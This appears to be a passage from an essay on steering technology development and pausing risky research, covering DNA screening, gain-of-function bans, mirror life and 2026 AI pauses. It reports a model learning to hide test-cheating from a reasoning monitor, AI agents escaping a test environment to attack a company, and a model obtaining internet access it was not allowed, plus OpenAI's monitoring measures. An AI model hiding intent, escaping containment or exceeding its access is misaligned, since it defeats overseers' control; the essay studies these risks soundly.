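The process can miss harms that customers cannot see, as it did with refrigerators. Early models used ammonia, which is poisonous, and manufacturers replaced it with CFCs. Nielsen counts this as a success for the market, since CFCs were safer for the household. But CFCs also damaged the ozone layer, and buyers had no evidence of this when they chose the safer product.

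Markets neglect harms that are delayed, that fall on third parties, or that are spread so thinly that nobody can easily measure them. Nielsen suggests that governments could tax risky technologies, and perhaps use the money for a venture fund that invests in protective ones. But to set the tax, somebody would have to measure the harm, which is hardest in the cases where markets fail. Public money can correct the market's incentives, but officials would still have to work out which technologies are protective before the fund could invest in them.

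### Alignment methods that also make AI more useful

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want. Sandberg wants reliable alignment methods to be developed before powerful AI, but some alignment methods have also made AI systems more useful, which may have sped up the development of powerful AI.

The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers from a model, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than 100 times larger. The method helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted investment and competitors. Nielsen and others argue that some alignment work has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence.

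In 2025 OpenAI researchers reported using one AI model to monitor the written reasoning of another as it worked on programming tasks. The monitor was good at catching the second model cheating, for example by passing a test without solving the problem. When the researchers used the monitor's judgement in training, the second model at first became more capable and better behaved. After much more training, it still cheated but had learned to hide its intentions from the monitor. The researchers suggested that developers might have to avoid training directly on a model's reasoning, even if this made the model less useful. A method can therefore reduce risk when used a little but increase it when used heavily, so a reviewer who assessed it only once could easily misjudge it.

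The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related problem with AI built for defence. Work intended to protect people from AI-enabled attacks may also help attackers, sometimes in unpredictable ways, because the same capabilities can be used for attack and defence.

An alignment method can speed up AI and still be worth having. Suppose the first superintelligent system would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe on its expected date, and that other safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. A new method removes a quarter of the risk but makes AI more profitable, so the system arrives two years early and researchers lose two years of other work. The risk is then:

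20% ÷ 0.9² × 0.75 ≈ 18.5%

The method still helps a little, but it would do harm if it brought the system forward by more than about 2.7 years. At three years, the risk would be about 20.6 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities well, but they are what people who disagree about a method should try to estimate.

There is also an argument for preferring methods that make systems more useful, because companies adopt them without being legally required to. The American armed forces, by contrast, took years to fully adopt nuclear weapon locks that they found inconvenient. And if companies would soon have discovered a profitable method anyway, the alignment researchers who published it may have sped up development by only a few months.

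Other developers may not use the method. Nielsen calls this the stability problem, and notes that small teams can often build systems better than the leading ones of a few years earlier. AI companies often say they have to build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen thinks they are right about their own systems, but that building them is likely to be destabilising because it will also lead to capable systems that nobody has aligned. Even an aligned system may be aligned with the wrong person. A model that nobody could divert from its instructions would be very useful to a dictator trying to find dissidents.

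### When the judgement is easier

Sandberg replies to the charge of vagueness that classifying technologies often fails but sometimes succeeds. Solar power is fairly obviously good on the whole, and a new long-lived poison is fairly obviously bad. Sandbrink and colleagues similarly conclude that anticipating a technology's effects and changing its timing are both "sometimes viable". Sandberg identifies three circumstances in which useful predictions are easier to make.

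He thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could predict that nuclear bombs would be more destructive long before they could build any. Likewise, research that makes a dangerous virus spread more easily is plainly risky. But people can't predict all of a technology's effects from its defining feature. Scientists took decades to think of nuclear winter, and people still disagree about whether nuclear weapons have made large wars more or less likely.

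A technology's effects are also easier to predict if it improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from what they already see. Sandberg expected language models to produce new kinds of scams just by getting better at what they already did. The steady fall in the cost of reading DNA suggests that keeping a genome private will eventually be almost impossible. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to study changes in quantity for the same reason. Such projections can still miss a threshold, such as the point at which defenders find nearly every flaw in a program.

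Slow or uneven diffusion helps because people can observe a technology's effects in one place before it reaches everywhere, as happened with cars. This eases the dilemma Collingridge described, since people can gather evidence while the technology is still fairly easy to control. *Technology Speed Limits* argues for limits that regulators adjust as they learn whether the technology is harmful. However, slow diffusion will not reveal a harm that appears only at full scale or takes decades to develop.

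Nielsen gives flame-retardant building materials as a clear example of a protective technology. They usually are protective, but asbestos is also flame-retardant. It protected people from fire by a mechanism that engineers understood, and it killed a great many people who inhaled its fibers. Reviewers therefore need to look for kinds of harm other than the one the technology was meant to prevent.

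### A procedure that someone can check

A funder or regulator can make the principle less vague by writing down five things before supporting a technology:

- **The hazard.** This should be a particular event, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a virus made from mail-order DNA. "Misuse of biotechnology" is too broad, because nobody could tell whether the project had reduced it.
- **The causal path.** This lists each step from the new technology to a smaller chance of the event, including what other people would have to do.
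- **The users.** These include opponents who might copy or steal the technology, as well as the people who would have to pay for it.
- **The side effects.** These are the other hazards it could worsen and the other technologies it could speed up.
- **The sign that would reverse the decision.** This is something an outsider could observe by a set date.

The procedure cannot settle disagreements about values, but it can narrow them. Bostrom and Nielsen could agree that cameras would make secret bomb-making harder and still disagree about whether to install them. The procedure also would not have helped the Soviet censors much, because they could not have named a hazard that hadn't occurred to them.

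DNA synthesis screening does well under this procedure. Before filling an order for custom DNA, a company can use software to look for sequences from dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. The hazard is that somebody obtains the parts of a dangerous virus by post, and screening prevents this by alerting the company, which then refuses the order.

DNA screening fails if the software does not recognise a dangerous sequence or if another company doesn't check its orders. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft used AI to redesign dangerous proteins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After developers improved the software, it still missed about 3 per cent of the versions most likely to work.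 The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

Companies that screen DNA orders pay for the screening and may lose impatient customers to competitors that skip it. Suppose companies with 80 per cent of the market screen, and their software catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders. Someone who placed a dangerous order with a supplier chosen at random would have a 76 per cent chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.95), but someone who found a supplier that did not screen would have no chance of being caught. A rule that covers every supplier would therefore help much more than better software at the most careful ones, and it has to include the machines that let laboratories make their own DNA. The American rules of 2024 applied to buyers with federal research funding, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace them.

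Screening has modest side effects. It delays some legitimate research, and a detailed public list of dangerous sequences might help an attacker, so companies may need to keep parts of the list secret. Another test with disguised orders could show whether to reverse the policy. If most suppliers still shipped such orders two years after a universal screening rule took effect, the government should stop relying on screening and spend more on defences that work after an outbreak begins.

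A general-purpose AI model is much harder to assess in this way. Sandberg warns that differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. The same model could help almost anyone to design a vaccine, find flaws in software or write a scam, and each use would lead to its effects by a different route. Nobody has a good way to add these effects together, and they may differ between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attack currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it, while defenders might eventually gain from AI in computer security.

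The procedure is more useful for particular decisions about the model. Suppose its developer can give the people who maintain widely used software several months of access before the public gets it. The hazard is criminals using the model to find flaws and attack hospitals or power stations. Early access lowers that risk if the maintainers find the flaws first and their customers install the repairs. The main side effects are that someone might steal the model, and that attackers can learn from published repairs where the flaws were. A sign that the plan needs to change could be a rise in attacks on flaws for which repairs exist but most customers have not installed them. In that case the developer should delay the public release or help customers install repairs faster.

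A developer must also decide whether the model will answer detailed questions about viruses, and whether to publish its internal settings so that anyone can modify it. Even a developer that makes all of these decisions well may be unable to show that building the model reduced risk overall. It would then have to justify the model by its expected benefits, and could not call it a protective technology just because some of its uses are protective.

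## What happened when researchers and companies tried to slow down?

People who cannot tell whether a technology will make them safer can still pause and try to find out. Biologists did this in 1974 with some of the first genetic engineering experiments, and AI companies did it several times in 2026. Between those dates, the American government suspended funding for certain research on dangerous viruses, and a group of biologists gave up the idea of creating mirror life before anyone knew how.

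We have much better evidence for some of these pauses than for others. We call a pause "announced" if we know about it only from the people who are pausing, and "verified" if someone independent has checked that the work stopped.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, creating recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

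In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. They advised caution, but not a halt, for experiments with other animal DNA, and the rest of molecular biology continued as before.

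Nobody had the legal power to enforce this request, and nobody inspected laboratories. Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere had observed the moratorium. He was not a neutral judge, but there are good reasons to believe him. Few laboratories could do the experiments, so few people could have broken the moratorium. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped invent the technique, so some of the scientists best able to do the experiments were asking everyone to wait. A scientist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without publishing the results, and publishing them would have revealed the violation.

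In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to resume experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants wanted a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens, to remain off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules for the scientists it paid.

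The moratorium lasted only seven months, and most of the evidence about the danger came later. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. Two years later, researchers reported that bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious in mice than the virus itself. By then NIH had begun to relax its rules.

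Biologists ended the moratorium without knowing whether their fears were justified. They had used the time to agree on precautions for studying the danger fairly safely. This was possible because bacteria can be weakened and kept in a sealed room, so a small experiment does not expose everyone.

Critics objected that the scientists had judged their own field, and that the organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a local moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The council let the work go ahead in February 1977, after a panel of residents had heard both sides and recommended extra precautions.

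### Pathogen research, 2014 to 2026

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic, or that somebody might copy the work to make a weapon. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the halt lasted about a year.

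In 2014, staff at American federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The government responded that October by stopping new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air among mammals. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology. The government asked scientists who already had funding for these experiments to stop voluntarily.

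The US government could enforce the pause on new work only by withholding funding, which gave it no control over private or foreign laboratories. NIH halted 21 projects but later let about half of them continue. Outsiders could check this pause more easily than the one in 1974 because grants leave public records, but those records could not show whether a laboratory was doing the same work with other funding.

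During the pause, the government commissioned a risk study of about a thousand pages. It mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because records of laboratory accidents were too poor to support a reliable estimate of the absolute risk. In December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing risky proposals, and NIH ended the pause, although, as with recombinant DNA, no one had yet measured the danger. This time the procedure was also hard for outsiders to judge. Reviewers then approved flu projects in both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories, which the public learned only when the journal *Science* reported it in 2019.

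In May 2025 the president ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy. NIH carried out the suspension through two notices that spring, both listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Officials took more than fourteen months to finish the policy, which shows how a pause that depends on an unwritten policy can last much longer than planned.

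The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the suspension with a lasting ban on federal funding for experiments that meet two conditions. First, the experiment must aim at one of seven outcomes or carry a substantial risk of producing one. These outcomes include making an organism more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. Second, the experiment must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals cannot handle. If a project might meet this definition but the researchers think it does not, an independent panel must review it before an agency can fund it.

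The second condition leaves a lot to judgement. Scientists who adapt a human virus to infect mice, for example, change the range of animals it can infect, which is one of the seven outcomes. Whether the ban applies then depends on how much harm the adapted virus could do to society, and the scientists must make the first assessment. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules fear that the wording will cause confusion. Manson and others found the same weakness in the precautionary principle.

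Enforcement is stricter than it was in 2014. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the definition, and the panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. If an experiment unexpectedly meets the definition, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Universities that receive such funding must also report dangerous work they fund in other ways. But officials can only encourage a laboratory with no federal money to follow the rules, and they concede in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation.

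The ban also exempts purely computational work, including the design of new organisms with AI, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a government list. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make the organism. The exemption avoids shutting down a large field of ordinary biology, but the United States then relies on control of laboratories to stop designs from being built, even though anyone could copy those designs and send them abroad.

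Supporters think the ban is overdue. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Wain-Hobson welcomes its coverage of bird flu experiments like those of 2011. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls it the first explicit prohibition of its kind. But Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports fears that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy does allow work on medical products and tells reviewers to weigh possible benefits, so how much preparedness is lost will depend heavily on how cautious the reviewers are.

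Neither the suspension nor the ban has a fixed end. The suspension continues until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review panel exists. The policy sets the deadline for this guidance at 120 days in one place and 180 in another, meaning mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Officials must review the ban at least every four years, but the ban can continue without anyone showing that the research is still dangerous.

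### Mirror life, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. Some of the 38 had previously hoped to make such cells. The group recommended that nobody do so unless strong new evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror-image molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

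Nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium, so the scientists were mostly giving up a distant goal. Restraint required little sacrifice, since no company had a product to withdraw and few people had built careers on the project. Nobody could verify that every laboratory in the world had given up the idea, but for the moment a secret attempt would probably have failed anyway.

The warning led to a series of international meetings, and in 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Most of the remaining dispute is about where research should stop. One disputed step is building a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It would make mirror proteins much easier to produce, which would help both drug researchers and anyone trying to build a whole mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a Chinese chemist whose laboratory makes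 mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms are a remote prospect and should not be a reason to halt work on the molecules. Zhu has a professional interest in the question, as does almost everyone with the expertise to answer it.

RAND, an American research organisation, takes a harder line, arguing that action has to come before the first mirror organism exists because the experiment that creates it might also make containment impossible. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the RAND report. RAND expects few reliable warning signs. It recommends that the United States work openly with China and other scientific powers, since materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy, which would also make rivals suspicious. It also recommends combining reduced incentives to create mirror life with monitoring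 and verification.

This is a good plan if the danger is as great as the scientists fear, but the report is not independent evidence that it is. It treats the possibility as sufficient reason to plan. RAND's claim that containment would be impossible also combines two problems, containing the organism and containing the knowledge of how to reproduce it. A sealed laboratory might hold the first organism for a while, but RAND's *Mirror Life* points out that this knowledge could spread quickly, and other laboratories might be less careful.

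The exception for strong evidence of safety is also much harder to use than its counterpart at Asilomar. Biologists tested the danger of recombinant DNA with weakened bacteria and mice. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to individual mirror-image molecules, but the most direct way to test how a mirror bacterium behaves in an animal is to make one. The moratorium may therefore last until indirect evidence makes scientists confident enough that mirror bacteria are safe, or until someone violates it.

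Governments have done little so far about mirror life. At the end of July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy response. Three days earlier, however, the United States had released a ban on dangerous gain-of-function research that includes the creation of mirror organisms in a footnote, though only for federally funded work. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* is an introduction for officials who might come across the idea in a briefing, which suggests how early the discussion still is.

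### Calls to pace AI

The first well-known call to halt AI development came in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. None of the leading companies did so, but by 2026 some of them were asking for something similar.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February of that year, however, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic openly gave competition as the reason, and rivalry had much the same effect in Bostrom's Manhattan Project example.

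In late July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They worried most that AI systems that do AI research might improve faster than people could keep them under control. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow progress across the whole industry, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because of the political circumstances. The vagueness made it easier for people with different views to sign, but left open who would decide to slow down, and when.

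Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that Amodei considered the 2023 letter premature because the models of that time could not act on their own for long or deceive anyone. He compared studying their dangers to learning human psychology from bacteria. He changed his mind because AI companies were beginning to use AI to build better AI, and because in July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, because even a safety report hundreds of pages long contains only what the company chooses to include.

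This argument rests on option value as well as fear. Amodei thought that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, since the dangerous behaviour did not yet exist, and that one in 2026 could teach them a lot. But people can use the same reasoning to put off a pause indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. Anyone who accepts the argument should say in advance what would make a pause too late.

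### What OpenAI paused

After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the pause covered only reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

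OpenAI wanted to test its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended before it started the large run. It published no threshold for this evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether the models had met one. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI was more specific about its new precautions. It isolated risky work from the internet more thoroughly and extended its automatic monitoring of models in training. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are otherwise supposed to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. Monitoring on that scale suggests that OpenAI did more than issue a statement, although the estimate is its own.

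A second pause followed in September, after another research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and halted most internal use of them. It used its own AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences, fixed those they found, and resumed on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents had found no easy route to the internet that would have let them hide their activity.

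Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The outside evidence therefore confirms some of the problems, but we depend on OpenAI's own account for the pause itself and most of what the company did during it.

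People learned something during these pauses. OpenAI found previously unknown flaws in its own systems and in software that many other companies use. It learned mainly about security, which engineers can test and repair within days. Eleven days is very little time to find out whether a model's aims can be trusted, and OpenAI did not claim to have settled this.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". Anthropic had just announced that it too had paused some of its riskier training over the summer. The two companies had paused different work at different times, and each could resume whenever it liked.

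### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. The company did this mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no accident had prompted the decision.

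He called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would give up nearly half its lead. But a delay can set a company back and still do little for safety. In the earlier examples, the first superintelligent system carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and research removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year. At that rate, six weeks of research lowers the risk from 20 per cent to about 19.8. Anthropic's delay could have done much more for safety than that if thieves would otherwise have stolen the model, because the company would have repaired a particular weakness in time.

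UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller research projects during the pause, and that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the model's abilities to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei promised to extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress on security in January.

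Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, argues that nobody outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, because no outsider saw the original schedule and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. But the post also mentions the best evidence that the delay is real. In October, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, it told investors in a legal filing that it had postponed the training of a new model by more than a month. A company that lies in such a filing can face serious penalties, so the claim is more credible than an ordinary announcement. It is still the company's own statement, though, and does not show how well Anthropic used the time.

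In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that voluntary steps are inadequate and that Congress should make rules for every company. He said the danger depends on how people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. He also wanted a speed limit that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new leading model to help build the next. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety research.

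The effect of such a limit depends on how quickly AI can build its successor. If each generation took six months, a 60-day wait would reduce generations per year from 2 to about 1.5. If AI could do the same work in 30 days, there would be 12 generations a year without a limit, 8 with a 14-day wait, 4 with a 60-day wait and 3 with a 90-day wait. So the rule would slow development most when progress was fastest, which is when people would most need the time. This assumes that nobody works on the next model during the wait. If a company had an exemption for safety research, it would also have to decide honestly which research qualified.

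Mowshowitz, who wants to go further, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that careful work will make AI turn out well. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how far an AI system may exceed human intelligence. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

### The case against slowing AI

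Smaller companies object that a slowdown would protect the leading ones. David Bellamy, who works at an institute in the United Arab Emirates, believes its model is about six months behind the best. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he said that whoever had the strongest model during an industry-wide freeze would dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, made a similar argument about a slowdown that the large companies arranged privately. Four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

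This suspicion has some historical basis. Sandberg found that established industries have often appealed to the public interest to try to restrict their competitors, as dairy producers did with margarine and music companies did with recording machines. A sceptic quoted in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* adds that most business customers don't use the newest models, so AI companies could save billions on training and go on selling what they already have. None of this shows that the danger is imaginary, since people can profit from a warning that is true.

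President Trump and others make a different objection, that China would overtake the United States. The two objections can't both apply with full force to the same policy. If everyone pauses, the leading companies keep their advantage, but China doesn't catch up. If only the leading American companies pause, Chinese companies may catch up, and so may Bellamy's institute. A pause that applied only above a certain level of ability would let smaller companies keep improving until they reached that level. This would answer much of their complaint but make the agreement with China more important.

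Supporters of a slowdown mostly accept this. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause that would begin only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. Susan Rice, a former American national security adviser, has called for a negotiated freeze with China. Such conditions make a pause less damaging to those who join, but a single refusal can prevent it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the result is that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

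Governments can restrict AI without an international agreement. According to Fortune's report on the employees' letter, Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks that summer to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. These were the firmest restrictions of the year because they were mandatory, but they applied only to the use of finished models, so companies could still train new ones.

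### When does restraint hold?

The table applies Sandberg's three conditions for a successful ban to the four cases.

| | Large, visible facilities? | Weak demand? | One authority? | Evidence that work stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No | No | No | Scientific publications |
| Pathogen research | Partly | Mostly | For federal money only | Grant records |
| Mirror life | No | Yes, so far | No | Statements by scientists and funders |
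| Frontier AI | Yes | No | No | Company statements and one legal filing |

By these standards the recombinant DNA moratorium should have failed. It probably held because it was short and the scientists expected to resume. Sandberg's examples are mostly lasting bans, and goodwill that can sustain a seven-month pause would not last seven years. He also notes that bans affect research on a technology more than its use. Researchers usually work in the open for institutions that obey the law, and they need grants and a good reputation. Decades of drug prohibition, for example, greatly reduced research on banned drugs while millions of people kept taking them.

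A government can also do a lot to slow a field by controlling something that everyone in it needs. In 2006 the United States barred its banks from processing payments to online gambling sites. Determined gamblers could get around the ban, but it prevented a large industry from forming to serve American customers. Federal grants have a similar role in pathogen research. They will matter less if private money replaces them, as it did in embryonic stem cell research.

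Restraint on mirror life is easier because few people want to create it, but that could change. A military might come to believe it could control a mirror organism, or drug companies might want to make mirror proteins in living cells. Sandberg compares the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. An international organisation inspects for chemical weapons, and the ban has kept them much rarer than they could be, despite some violations. The biological weapons treaty has no such body and depends largely on taboo. Restraint on mirror life also depends on taboo at present, and the time to add inspections is now, while hardly anyone wants to make mirror organisms.

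AI is the opposite case. Demand for it is extremely strong, and its large data centres would be difficult to hide because they are enormous and use as much electricity as a city. But outsiders looking at a data centre cannot easily tell whether the computers inside are training a new model or running an old one for customers. A government could enforce a pause through the data centres and the supply of advanced chips, but it would need inspectors with access to the machines, and none of the pauses of 2026 had them.

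Narrowly defined limits can also leave room for similar work to continue. The ban on blinding laser weapons held, but countries developed lasers that dazzle people instead. Anthropic delayed pretraining while smaller research went on, and in August OpenAI stopped one kind of training for some of its models. A company may have good reasons for each exception, but if most of the work falls outside the limits, they may do little to slow the company down or make the public safer.

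### The pauses nobody remembers

All four cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember Asilomar because scientists announced a moratorium, held a conference that reporters attended, and later won Nobel prizes. A researcher who quietly drops a dangerous experiment leaves no record, and neither does a group that discusses a pause and fails to agree on one.

Suppose 20 of 100 attempts at restraint succeeded. If half of the successes became well known but only a tenth of the failures did, we would know of 10 successes and 8 failures. Restraint would appear to work more than half the time, when it worked one time in five. If failures attracted more attention, perhaps because they ended in scandal, we would underestimate how often restraint works. To find the true rate, a historian would have to start from a complete list, such as every call for a moratorium in the main scientific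 journals over several decades, and trace what happened to each.

Sandberg found that historians dispute the scope and effect of China's historical bans on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, which people often cite as examples of states that stopped a technology.

It is also hard to judge whether the recombinant DNA moratorium succeeded. No epidemic followed the experiments, but later research indicated that the danger had been small, so there would probably have been none even if everyone had ignored the moratorium. The scientists were still right to wait, given what they knew in 1974. But a case with so little danger does not show how well a voluntary pause would hold, or how much it would help, if one laboratory's mistake could kill millions of people.
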